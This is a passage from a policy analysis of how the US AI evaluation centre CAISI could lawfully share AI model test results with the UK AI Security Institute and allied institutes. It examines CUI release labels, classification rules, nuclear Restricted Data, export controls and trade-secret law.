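The memorandum was due to lapse after one year, on 26 November 2025, or earlier if the Air Force revised the underlying instruction. No renewal has been found. The policy survived for a time in a supplement that the Air Force's command for Europe and Africa issued in July 2025. The supplement repeats that CUI without NOFORN or another dissemination limit needs no foreign disclosure review, and cites the Under Secretary's memorandum as authority. But it is stricter about documents with no release label. Staff must put a label on anything they intend to share, and when a document arrives from outside the command without one, they must ask its originator to update the markings. If time is short, they may change the banner themselves and notify the originator.

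In September 2026, the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) still listed the March 2020 version of Instruction 5200.48 in its *DoW Instructions*, with no change recorded. The instruction's text therefore still requires an approval that the Under Secretary dropped in 2024. The expiry of the Air Force's memorandum did not cancel the Under Secretary's, but an officer who reads only the instruction would not know that the policy had changed.

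None of these documents binds CAISI, but they give Commerce a precedent for a standing authorization, under which staff apply set conditions without a disclosure officer having to approve each item. The precedent is narrower than the phrase "without further coordination" suggests, because the sender must still judge every recipient's purpose and recognize when the law governing a category of information requires approval.

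### Testing portions A to D

Portion A, the score and threshold judgement, is probably uncontrolled. If so, the four conditions do not apply, and CAISI needs no lawful government purpose under the CUI rule to send it. If CAISI marked the portion as proprietary, it could easily show this purpose for a joint evaluation, but the developer's legal protection would still apply.

The case for a lawful government purpose is strong for the parts of portion B that qualify as CUI. A British rerun would check the American score and might expose a fault in the tasks, so it would further CAISI's own work even on the narrow reading. The case is weaker for a Network member that has no plan to run the evaluation and only wants to see how the Americans did it. If CAISI relied on the export-controlled category, the transfer would also have to comply with the export rules.

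The purpose for portion C depends on who will read it. UK AISI's testers could study the model's steps as part of joint work, and CAISI could defend that under its testing remit. British network defenders would want details of the flaw itself, and protecting British computers is not closely related to evaluating models. If American agencies ran the same product, CAISI might argue that a break-in at an ally could spread to them. It could also ask an American agency with a cyber-defence mandate to share the details, which would have a firmer legal purpose. In either case, the holder should ask how the British government separates defenders from people who break into networks, because the same transcript is useful to both.

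Only some of portion D clearly passes the test. UK AISI needs the model's version and settings to interpret the score, so sharing them furthers the same purpose as sharing portion A. It has less need for the developer's training methods or launch plans, though "furthers" is loose enough that CAISI could argue for sharing some of them. That argument would not be enough, because the Trade Secrets Act requires legal authority for the disclosure and a useful purpose does not provide it. CAISI cannot share the confidential parts of portion D unless the developer consents or another law permits it.

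## Labels that bar or permit foreign release

A limited dissemination control, which is the last part of the CUI banner, can bar the transfer of a result to UK AISI even if UK AISI has a lawful purpose for receiving it. An agency that wants to restrict CUI further than the purpose test does must use one of the labels that the National Archives lists, unless the law behind a CUI Specified category provides another method. In November 2026, ISOO still listed its 2018 notice on these labels as in effect.

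Four of the ten labels (NOFORN, REL TO, DISPLAY ONLY and RELIDO) deal directly with foreign release, and a fifth, DL ONLY, can name any recipient. FED ONLY and FEDCON exclude foreign governments without mentioning them. FED ONLY limits information to federal executive branch employees and members of the US armed forces, and FEDCON adds federal contractors who need it for their contract. NOCON excludes contractors but allows state, local and tribal employees. The last two labels protect lawyers' advice and working papers, and agencies may use them only with the registry's legal privilege category.

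| Label | What a foreign recipient may get | Who may apply it | May the recipient keep a copy? | Decision needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | Nothing | Designating agency, or a holder with its approval | No | That the restriction is justified |
| REL TO | Access, if its country or organization is listed | Same | Yes | Approval through foreign disclosure procedures |
| DISPLAY ONLY | A view of the information, if listed | Same | No | Approval through foreign disclosure procedures |
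| RELIDO | Whatever a senior disclosure official allows | Only agencies eligible to use it on classified intelligence | Depends on the official | The originator's authorization, then usually the official's decision |
| DL ONLY | Access, if named on the attached list | Designating agency, or a holder with its approval | The label does not forbid it | Who goes on the list |
| No label | Access, if the transfer passes the purpose test and other laws allow it | Not applicable | Yes | The holder's judgement of the recipient's purpose |

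### Whom NOFORN excludes

NOFORN bars release "in any form" to foreign governments, foreign nationals, foreign or international organizations, and anyone who is not a US citizen. An official who described portion C to a British colleague over the telephone would violate it, as would one who emailed the transcripts.

NOFORN also applies inside CAISI. If CAISI marked the test tasks in portion B NOFORN, a Canadian employee who had written them could not read the report on her own test. The Department of Commerce evidently expects to host foreigners, because its CUI guidelines list "Foreign Guest Researchers" as an example of a foreign entity with which a bureau might make a sharing agreement. FED ONLY would keep a result inside the government without excluding non-citizen employees, since it depends on who employs the reader. A guest researcher who was neither an employee nor a contractor would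 still need to be on a DL ONLY list.

NOFORN can also keep information from the people best able to reduce the danger. If a German company made the flawed software in portion C, CAISI could not tell it about the flaw while the label remained. An American manufacturer could receive the details but would have to keep them from any non-citizen on its repair team.

### REL TO records an approval

REL TO lists the countries and international organizations that may receive the information. "USA" always comes first, followed by three-letter country codes in alphabetical order and then four-letter codes for coalitions and organizations. If Commerce had cleared portion C for Britain, its banner would read "CUI//ISVI//REL TO USA, GBR".

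Under the Archives' definition, the designating agency can add "GBR" only if it has already found the information releasable, or released it, "through established foreign disclosure procedures and channels". The code records that decision for later holders and does not itself authorize release. If an evaluator added it simply because UK AISI seemed trustworthy, the page would look the same as a properly approved one, and a colleague might send it to London in good faith.

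REL TO requires someone to have approved the release, but the approval can come long before the document. The definition uses the word "predetermined" and does not require a new decision for each page, so the approval can be either a standing authorization or given item by item. For example, a Commerce official could clear all the cyber test tasks written for a joint evaluation before it began, and evaluators could then label each task as they finished it.

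Advance approval works well for portion B, because the official can know roughly what the tasks will contain. It is riskier for portion C, because an approval for "transcripts from the joint cyber test" would also cover the unforeseen flaw. A better definition would exclude any transcript that contains a working attack on a product flaw that has no fix. Evaluators would then have to identify those transcripts before applying the label.

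REL TO names countries, but CAISI wants to deal with a particular institute. The sender must still judge each recipient's purpose, so the code "GBR" would not by itself justify sending portion C to the British trade ministry.

DISPLAY ONLY requires the same kind of approval, but the foreign recipient may not keep a copy in any medium. British testers could read the transcripts on a screen in CAISI's office, which might be enough for them to understand how the model found the flaw. Viewing alone would be of little use for portion B, because the testers could not rerun a large set of tasks from memory. It also would not fully protect a short attack in portion C, which a specialist might remember well enough to rebuild.

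### Does Commerce have a disclosure procedure?

The armed forces have procedures for approving foreign release of unclassified information. The Department of the Navy's *Foreign Disclosure Manual* (2007) assigns responsibilities for releasing both CUI and classified military information to foreigners. The Department of Defense's training slides, *Controlled Unclassified Information Markings* (2020), direct staff who want to use REL TO to consult their foreign disclosure office.

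Commerce has no obvious equivalent. Its 2019 guidelines allow bureaus to use REL TO and DISPLAY ONLY. They require foreign recipients to be authorized to receive the CUI and to understand how to handle it, and they call for a formal agreement where feasible. But these conditions do not name an official who approves foreign release or explain how to request approval, and neither does Commerce's staff course. The Department of Commerce's *National Security Information Classification Guide* (2024) has a section on foreign disclosure, but the guide mainly covers classified information and refers staff to the CUI policy for marking and protecting CUI.

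Commerce may have an internal approval procedure that is not in these documents. If it does not, CAISI is allowed to use the REL TO label but has no one to give the approval that the label is supposed to record.

Commerce could fix this without a new law. Under the registry, each agency's CUI policy sets out which staff may use the labels and when. ISOO's September 2026 notice also lets part of a department adopt its own CUI policy if the department's senior CUI official approves it. NIST could therefore write a policy, subject to approval by Commerce's chief information officer, that names a disclosure official for AI test results and sets out what that person must consider. NIST should do this before it has a result it urgently wants to share, because the Archives' definition requires "established" procedures.

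The staff course's list of labels ends with DISPLAY ONLY, and beneath it the Department of Commerce added the note "For use only by the Intelligence and Defense communities". If the note refers to DISPLAY ONLY, it conflicts with the 2019 guidelines, which let Commerce bureaus use that label. The Archives imposes this kind of eligibility condition only on RELIDO. CAISI should ask the chief information officer which labels the note covers before relying on DISPLAY ONLY.

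### RELIDO and DL ONLY

RELIDO is short for "releasable by information disclosure official". An agency that uses this label authorizes a Senior Foreign Disclosure and Release Authority to make further decisions about sharing intelligence that has no restrictive label. The agency does not choose the countries itself.

Only agencies that may use RELIDO on classified intelligence may use it on CUI, and they must apply it in the same way to both. The restriction makes sense because the label depends on a particular official and on intelligence procedures. The definition even waives that official's review of some RELIDO material for people who work under the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency. If a CAISI evaluator wrote RELIDO on portion B, there might be nobody at Commerce with the authority to act on it. The 2019 guidelines leave RELIDO off Commerce's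 list, although the staff course includes it among its examples. An eligible intelligence agency that took part in the test could still use it on CUI that it had designated itself.

DL ONLY is more useful to CAISI because it limits access to the people, organizations or other entities on an attached list. CAISI could list UK AISI's cyber team, or three of its testers, instead of the whole United Kingdom. Commerce encourages its bureaus to use this label. The Archives' definition does not exclude foreign recipients and, unlike the definition of REL TO, does not mention foreign disclosure procedures.

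Under that wording, CAISI could put UK AISI on a DL ONLY list even if Commerce had no procedure to support REL TO. Some officials might object that this evades the approval REL TO requires. The objection has some merit, since the same people would receive the same page under either label. CAISI would be wise to ask Commerce's lawyers before making DL ONLY its usual method.

A list cannot override limits in a law, regulation or government-wide policy, so adding UK AISI would not solve the trade-secret problem in portion D. A list does override other labels, so taken literally, one that included UK AISI would override NOFORN on the same page. CAISI should still remove the NOFORN label so that British readers don't receive a page whose label appears to bar them from reading it.

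### CUI with no label

A page marked only "CUI//ISVI" can go to more foreign recipients than one marked "CUI//ISVI//REL TO USA, GBR". With no release label, a recipient from any country may qualify if the transfer passes the purpose test and no other law prevents it. REL TO permits release "only" to those listed, so the second page can go to Britain but not to Japan. Under the Department of Defense's February 2024 memorandum, likewise, an express NOFORN marking bars sharing, but the lack of a release label does not.

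Intelligence agencies, by contrast, treat most intelligence created after 28 June 2010 that has no foreign release label as if it were marked RELIDO, so a disclosure official must normally review it before foreign release. Someone who moved from an intelligence agency to CAISI could easily assume that unlabelled CUI needs the same review.

The Pentagon's 2020 slides treated unlabelled CUI more strictly than its later memorandum does. If a document contained some paragraphs marked plain "CUI" and others marked REL TO, its banner had to read NOFORN, even though no paragraph was NOFORN. That rule made sense when the Pentagon required a disclosure decision before any foreign release, because nobody had cleared the plain paragraphs, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 policy. The Pentagon has since issued a new edition, *Controlled Unclassified Information Markings* (2024), and staff should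 check the older rule against it.

### Limits on restriction, and the case for NOFORN by default

Only the designating agency may put one of these labels on CUI or approve someone else's request to do so. If a specialist at the Department of Energy received CAISI's report and thought that portion B should stay in the United States, she could ask Commerce to add NOFORN but could not add it herself. She would have to follow any label already on the report.

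Section 2002.16(b)(4) of the Code of Federal Regulations allows agencies, including Commerce, to use a label only if doing so furthers a lawful government purpose or if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. A holder with "significant doubt" about whether a label is appropriate should consult the designating agency's policy, and should not apply the label if that doubt remains.

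For the last step, Commerce's guidelines instead tell staff who are still in doubt to consult the senior CUI official. This is compatible with the federal rule if the official resolves the doubt. If doubt remains, the evaluator should leave the label off, because the federal rule overrides an agency's own requirements where they conflict.

This rule prevents needless use of NOFORN, but applying it to REL TO can allow wider foreign release. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether Commerce has approved portion C for Britain. Leaving off REL TO would produce a plain CUI page, which another holder might lawfully send to Japan or Kenya. The evaluator would do better to hold the page until Commerce confirms what it approved.

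The main argument for marking every sensitive result NOFORN at first is that releasing one by mistake is permanent. Commerce can quickly remove a label, but it cannot recover a transcript stolen from a foreign ministry. CAISI's evaluators understand models but may know little about the security of foreign networks. Results marked only as CUI can also pass through several American agencies, and a holder in any of them might decide that a foreign recipient qualifies. NOFORN would prevent anyone from sending a result abroad until Commerce had considered it.

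That protection may delay a warning to London until it is too late, and in the meantime neither CAISI's non-citizen staff nor a foreign software manufacturer can see the result. Agencies also have a record of marking too much, so a label meant to be temporary might stay. The more basic difficulty is legal, because the rule allows labels only for necessary restrictions, and a default applies to every result before anyone has asked whether that result needs it.

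Even the Pentagon's stricter 2020 policy did not allow NOFORN as a general precaution. It reserved the label for intelligence and a few exceptions, including naval nuclear propulsion, unclassified controlled nuclear information, and CUI with an export control or licensing requirement. Under that policy, ordinary vulnerability details in portion C would have qualified only if they fell within an exception, and portion B only if an export rule covered it. The registry does not impose these limits on Commerce, but they show that a department with far more secrets than CAISI managed without NOFORN as a default.

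CAISI can be cautious and still follow the rule more closely. It can hold a new report for a few days while an official reads it, which requires no label, and then mark particular paragraphs NOFORN for reasons it can state. A paragraph describing an attack on an unpatched product would be a good candidate for the label until a patch is available, with a date set for Commerce to reconsider it.

### One report, three requests

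Suppose that Commerce has set up a disclosure procedure and cleared portions A to C for Britain, and that all of B and C qualifies as vulnerability information. CAISI keeps D and E in a separate file. Portion A fits no CUI category, so CAISI marks it "(U)", for unclassified, and cannot add REL TO. Each paragraph in B and C begins "(CUI//ISVI//REL TO USA, GBR)", and the banner contains the same list.

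Before CAISI sends the report, an evaluator notices that one paragraph in portion C names American agencies that still run the flawed software. Commerce decides it must not go abroad, so CAISI changes the paragraph's mark to "(CUI//ISVI//NF)", where NF is short for NOFORN. The banner has to cover all the CUI in the document, so it can no longer mark the whole report as releasable to Britain. Under the Pentagon's 2020 slides, NOFORN takes precedence over REL TO. If CAISI follows the same practice, "CUI//ISVI//NOFORN" will appear on every page with CUI, including pages of test tasks that Commerce has already cleared for Britain.

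A banner can be a poor guide to a page's contents. Commerce's classification guide has the FEDCON label on every page, although nearly every paragraph in its opening chapters is marked "(U)".

Because CAISI marked each paragraph, it can prepare an extract by copying everything except the NOFORN paragraph into a new document and restoring the REL TO banner. CAISI doesn't need a new disclosure decision, since Commerce has already cleared the remaining text. Staff must still check that this text does not reveal what was removed, for example through a server name in a transcript or a reference to "the agencies listed above". Without portion marks, CAISI would have to review the whole report again.

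Japan then asks for the extract. CAISI can send portion A without changing any label, but B and C are cleared only for Britain. The disclosure official has to make a new decision, which may differ for the two portions. If Japan's institute plans to rerun the test, she might approve B now and postpone C until the manufacturer has fixed the software. The paragraphs in B would then be marked "REL TO USA, GBR, JPN", and those in C would keep their current marking.

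A document containing both portions could list only Britain, because Japan may not see all of it. CAISI would therefore make a second extract for Japan with portions A and B. It should also tell UK AISI about the new approval, because the British copies still have the old list and British testers would otherwise have reason to refuse to discuss portion B with their Japanese colleagues.

Finally, the whole Network asks for portions A to C, so CAISI would need approval for nine recipients. Unless the Network has its own code, the banner would have to list eight countries separately and add an organization code for the European Union. The Pentagon's slides use "FVEY", the code for the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, in their REL TO example. That code would not work here, because the partnership includes New Zealand, which is not in the Network, and leaves out six of the nine recipients.

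One decision could cover all nine members, but the official would have to be satisfied with each. If she refused one member access to portion B, CAISI could not put B in a folder that every member can open. It could put only portion A in the folder and send B separately to the other eight. For a joint evaluation, CAISI could avoid some of this work by seeking approval for the test tasks when the members agree to take part, before any of them asks for a result.

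## Results that need a separate approval whatever their label

Commerce could clear a page for release to Britain, mark it REL TO and still have no right to send it, because the CUI rule does not override other laws. Four sets of laws matter for AI evaluation results. Each has its own decision-maker, whose approval does not bind the others. For example, a developer can agree to share its trade secrets with the British government, but it cannot declassify anything.

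| Barrier | What triggers it | Who decides on foreign release | Can one decision cover a class? | Portions it may catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Disclosure could damage national security, or the text repeats something already classified | The agency where the information originated | Yes, within limits on country, subject and level | A, and parts of B and C |
| Restricted Data | The information concerns nuclear weapons or the production of their materials | The Energy and Defense Departments, under a formal agreement | Yes, for subjects within the agreement | E |
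| Export controls | Controlled technology or software goes to a foreigner | Commerce, or State for military items | Yes, through published exceptions | Parts of B and C |
| Company secrets | The information is commercially confidential | The company, unless a law authorizes disclosure | Yes, if the company consents in advance | D, perhaps A |

### Classified results and Executive Order 14409

Portion A, the cyber score and threshold judgement, probably fits no CUI category, so officials who want to protect it may consider classifying it. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, lets an authorized official classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. The information must fall within a listed subject, such as scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. A high score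 for breaking into well-defended networks might meet these requirements, but the lack of a suitable CUI category would not by itself justify classification.

A newer order makes cyber results more likely to be classified. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3(a) directs several departments to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August 2026.

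The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the federal cyber-defence agency. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, is only consulted on the design of the process. CAISI may therefore run a cyber test and write the report while another department controls the most important conclusion.

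The order allows the departments to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A British tester is a researcher in the ordinary sense, but the order also requires officials to follow existing law, which does not let them give classified information to a foreign government employee merely because she does research. The order has no provision on foreign governments, so the older disclosure rules still apply, with no faster route for allies.

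The benchmarking process is classified, but the order does not specify whether that covers the tasks, the threshold, each model's score or all of them. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for related records, distinguishes in its *Complaint* (2026) between the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework for developers in section 3(b), which it believes is unclassified. The government has since withheld that framework, partly under the exemption for classified information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

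CAISI can reduce the problem by wording portion A carefully. For example, portion A could report that the model solved 71% of CAISI's own cyber tasks and passed a threshold that CAISI set. That statement can remain unclassified if no official has classified its contents. If portion A adds that the NSA designated the model a covered frontier model, it may repeat a classified decision. Staff who restate classified information in a new document must carry over its classification, even if nobody has made a new classification decision.

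Two facts that look harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. If the British government knows that one model scored 64% and another 71%, and learns that the NSA designated only the second, it can estimate where the classified threshold lies. The estimate would be rough because the tests differ, but it would improve with each additional model. CAISI would therefore need the NSA to rule on whether designations may appear beside unclassified scores.

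Portion C consists of the transcripts containing an unpatched flaw. If national security systems run the flawed product, an official could classify the details as a vulnerability of those systems. The government also has a process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Its 2017 charter includes the option of telling allied governments about a flaw at a classified level. If this process applies to portion C, CAISI should not promise the transcripts to the British government until the process is finished.

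### Classified testing with other agencies

CAISI tests with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the government created in November 2024 and CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security.

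CAISI's May 2026 developer agreements allow classified testing, and evaluators from across government may also take part in tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The taskforce's goal, according to a March briefing by NIST (2026), is to distribute findings to partners in the American national security community, which does not include allied institutes.

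The material that agencies bring into a secure room often makes a test result classified, but running the test there does not automatically do so. Suppose an NSA evaluator writes a task for portion B based on a technique that the agency saw a foreign intelligence service use. The task, and even the fact that the model solved it, could reveal what the NSA knows. CAISI could not approve sharing that task with Britain on its own. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government only if the other agency consents or a law, directive or presidential instruction allows it.

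Before the test begins, CAISI should therefore record who supplied each task. If it scores its own unclassified tasks separately, it can send those results without asking the NSA to review a mixed total. Intelligence agencies do something similar with "tearlines", passages written for a wider audience that leave out the more sensitive source material. A tearline for portion A could report the model's general level of ability and omit the tasks used to measure it.

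### How officials clear classified results for allies

The National Disclosure Policy is one of two sets of rules that govern most releases of classified information to allies. It covers classified military information, meaning classified information that the Defense Department produces or controls, and an interagency committee oversees it. The policy divides this information into eight categories and sets the highest classification level each country may receive in each category. A department can decide for itself whether to release information up to that level, but needs an exception from the committee or the most senior defence officials to release anything above it.

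Even within the ceilings, a release must meet five conditions. It must be consistent with American foreign policy and with American military security. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States must gain at least as much as it gives up, a condition that is easier to meet when UK AISI returns its own results than when it only receives a warning. Finally, the release must go no further than its purpose requires.

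Departments can issue a delegation letter instead of sending every paper to the committee. The letter names a foreign recipient, describes the information and its highest permitted level, and explains what staff must withhold. An officer then releases whatever the letter covers. This kind of standing authorization for classified information is much older than the CUI system. It works because an official has already examined the country, the subject and the level together.

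None of the policy's eight categories concerns AI models, although the one for applied research and development comes close if an evaluation has a military purpose. A classified result that belongs only to Commerce may fall outside the policy, in which case Commerce would have to decide for itself whether to share it. The policy also forbids officials from giving allies the false impression that they will receive classified information, so CAISI should settle whether classified results can be shared before inviting UK AISI to join a test that may produce them.

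Foreign disclosure of intelligence has its own rule, Intelligence Community Directive 403 of 2013. A senior official at each intelligence agency decides on disclosure and can delegate that authority to subordinate officers. The agency that originated the intelligence normally keeps control of it. The release must benefit the United States, and officials must expect the recipient to protect the material. As with military information, the senior official can approve a category of material in advance and leave officers to apply the decision.

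The NSA belongs to both systems because it is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, so the rules that cover a benchmark score depend on what the score contains. The NSA already exchanges signals intelligence with GCHQ, its British counterpart, but that channel does not extend to UK AISI, which is part of a civilian ministry. GCHQ would need American consent before passing a result to UK AISI.

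A workable delegation might allow short cyber judgements classified up to Secret to be shared with UK AISI's security-cleared testers before a model's release. This would suit portion A, but it would suit portion B only if the letter excluded tasks drawn from intelligence, because British testers would need the tasks themselves to rerun the evaluation. Portion C is the least suitable for delegation because nobody foresaw its flaw.

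### Nuclear answers and Restricted Data

Most classified information becomes secret because an official decides that it should, but nuclear weapons information is classified automatically under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. Lawyers often call such information "born secret".

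The definition does not depend on who produced the data. The Energy Department has long held that the definition can cover the work of private people who never had access to a government secret. The best-known test came in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it. Applying the definition to private speech remains contested.

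Portion E, the model's answers about nuclear weapons, avoids most of that dispute because it is in a government report. An answer that contains accurate weapons data that remain secret can be Restricted Data, even though a commercial model wrote it from public training material. An answer that repeats a declassified fact from a textbook is not Restricted Data. The difficult cases are answers that combine several public facts into a detail the government has never released.

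The testers' comments can be more sensitive than the model's answers. A wrong answer may contain no secret, but a specialist who corrects it may write one down. Even a tick beside a correct answer shows that someone with access to the real data agrees with it. For the same reason, the Energy Department generally tells its cleared staff not to comment on the accuracy of sensitive nuclear claims in public sources.

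CAISI's staff cannot settle these questions from general knowledge. A reviewer trained in the Energy Department's classification rules has to read the answers, preferably before anyone copies them from a secure computer. This is easier to arrange because the department and its laboratories already take part in the taskforce. Only the procedure in the Atomic Energy Act can remove information from the Restricted Data category, so a developer's public launch or a CAISI decision to end CUI controls would not do so.

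Sending Restricted Data abroad requires an agreement for cooperation, which an ordinary memorandum between two AI institutes cannot replace. The President must approve the agreement and find that it will promote American defence and security without unreasonable risk. Congress then has sixty days to consider any agreement on weapons.

Britain has the broadest such agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. In 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from provisions they had needed to renew every ten years. The agreement lets them exchange information on subjects including weapon design, military planning and defence against nuclear attack. It does not give every British official access to all Restricted Data. A joint office of the Energy and Defense Departments decides what may be shared under such agreements.

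Portion E fits the agreement's purposes poorly. The Atomic Energy Act allows the exchange of weapon design data where it is necessary to improve the partner's ability to design and build weapons, and only with a partner that has already made substantial progress. Testing a chatbot does not serve that aim. The Act also permits exchanges to evaluate what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons. That is closer to the purpose of a safety test, but the test concerns novices who ask a model how to make a weapon rather than enemies who can use one.

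If both departments accepted the second ground, they could approve a defined subject in advance, such as AI help with a particular stage of weapons work. The natural British reader would be a nuclear specialist at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains Britain's warheads. UK AISI might receive only that specialist's conclusion. The other eight recipients in the Network would need their own legal authority, and being a nuclear power would not give France access under Britain's agreement.

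A class decision about what is not secret would be more useful. The Energy Department could write a guide listing the conclusions that trained staff may treat as unclassified. The guide might allow "the model gave no significant help beyond public sources" but require a review of any sentence that names the step where the model did help. CAISI could then quickly send London a short judgement, without trying to fit the model's answers into a weapons agreement.

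### When a test method counts as an export

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. An email to London can be an export, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Maryland. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most civilian and dual-use items. The State Department controls technical data about military equipment under separate rules. Those rules would not normally apply to a test of a commercial model unless the test's tasks contained such data.

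Under the Export Administration Regulations, technology is information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the regulations control technology "required" for a listed item. In practice, that means the part of the technology specifically responsible for the performance that made the item worth controlling. Being clever or dangerous does not by itself make a method controlled technology, so an official has to name the item and explain how the prompt or task contributes to it.

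Most of portion B would not pass that test. A question asking a model to explain a software error, for example, does not teach the reader how to build a controlled product. The items most likely to pass concern "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences or avoids its monitoring tools to extract data or change how a program runs. The regulations control certain technology for developing such software. A prompt is more likely to qualify if it gives detailed instructions for building an attack than if it only asks for one.

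Portion C is a stronger candidate, because a full transcript may show each step of building a working attack. But the control excludes vulnerability disclosure, which covers communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the repair. CAISI could rely on that exclusion to send the details to a manufacturer in Germany, but less easily to send them to UK AISI's researchers, who want to study how the model behaved. The same transcript may therefore need different treatment depending on why the recipient wants it.

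Another exclusion covers published information, and a related one covers basic research that scientists intend to publish without restriction. Neither applies to results that CAISI wants to keep confidential. If CAISI had published portion B, the export rules would not apply to it, but developers could train on the tasks.

Even where a control applies, CAISI may not need a licence for each file. Licence Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the regulations, permits many exports to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use. The list has long included the national governments of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which are seven of the Network's nine possible recipients. The other two are Kenya, which is not on the list, and the European Union, which is not a national government. Some sensitive items are also ineligible for the exception.

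A different part of the exception may suit CAISI better. It covers exports by an American agency to carry out a government programme with foreign governments or international organizations, if the programme is authorized by law and the President controls it by other means. A formal programme of joint evaluations might qualify. As with the lawful government purpose test, CAISI would have a much stronger case if a statute or presidential instruction required it to exchange results. A separate exception covers certain cybersecurity items sent to most allied destinations. All of these are class approvals, but someone must still check that the item, recipient and use fall within them.

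### Export rules for the models themselves

In June 2026 the government went beyond controlling methods and technical data and restricted the models themselves. On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.

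The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown found that both powers were being used in a new way. A Commerce rule of January 2025 had extended controls to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but not to the model itself. Commerce had also told companies in three advisory opinions that giving a foreigner remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A customer of Anthropic has challenged the letter in court.

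If the invented report had concerned one of those models, the letter would probably not have stopped CAISI from sending the score to London, because it was addressed to Anthropic and controlled the models and access to them, not every fact about them. But a British tester who wanted to check the score by running portion B on the same model would have needed access that the letter restricted. Without that access, permission to share the test would have been of limited use.

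Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Protect Democracy. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The episode lasted eighteen days and produced no general rule for frontier models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a general rule in November, but it concerned computing power. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes controls on remote access to advanced chips and servers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and also removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that category.

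The bureau could still introduce controls on models later. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in a temporary holding category of the control list. The wording of that rule would determine whether information about a model's development, including parts of portion D, also needed a licence. CAISI should ask for an express exception for joint government evaluations while the bureau is drafting the rule, because asking after a test has started would cause the delay the exception is meant to avoid.

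### What the Trade Secrets Act protects

Portion D contains the developer's secrets, which neither the export rules nor a CUI label authorizes CAISI to disclose. Under the Trade Secrets Act, which has no exception for friendly governments, a federal employee who discloses them without legal authority can face up to a year in prison and removal from office.

The Act covers what employees learn by examining something as well as what companies hand over. It could therefore protect a commercially confidential fact that CAISI discovered in testing, even if the developer had not known it. This strengthens the argument that portion A is protected while the model is unreleased, but the Act protects a bad score only if it is commercially confidential.

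In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act only if it has the force of law and Congress granted the power to make it. An internal CAISI policy would fail that test. The Court also held that companies cannot sue directly under the Act, but they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. A developer could therefore challenge a planned transfer if it learned of it in time.

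The flaw in portion C is in the product of a manufacturer that signed no agreement. CAISI probably does not disclose the manufacturer's trade secret by reporting a flaw it found in a product on sale. That could change if the model broke into a private server and copied confidential source code into its transcript. The model developer's consent would not help in that case, because the developer has no right to release the code.

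### Data from cooperative research

Some of CAISI's partners work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside body. The law on these agreements, 15 USC 3710a, forbids the laboratory to disclose confidential commercial information it obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the partner.

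The second protection matters because it can cover material that government staff helped to create. Under the Trade Secrets Act, it could be disputed whose secret a jointly written test is, but the research law expressly allows the laboratory to withhold the test from publication. That power is discretionary, so CAISI could decide in advance to let named allied institutes see the results. It has no such choice about confidential information that came from the partner.

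This might arise with the chemistry benchmark DualChem. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI models, developed it under a research agreement with CAISI. It has 600 questions, and Scale has held data back so that models cannot learn the answers, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If portion B included held-back questions from a partner like Scale, CAISI would need to check the research agreement before sending those questions to London, whether or not the model developer had given permission.

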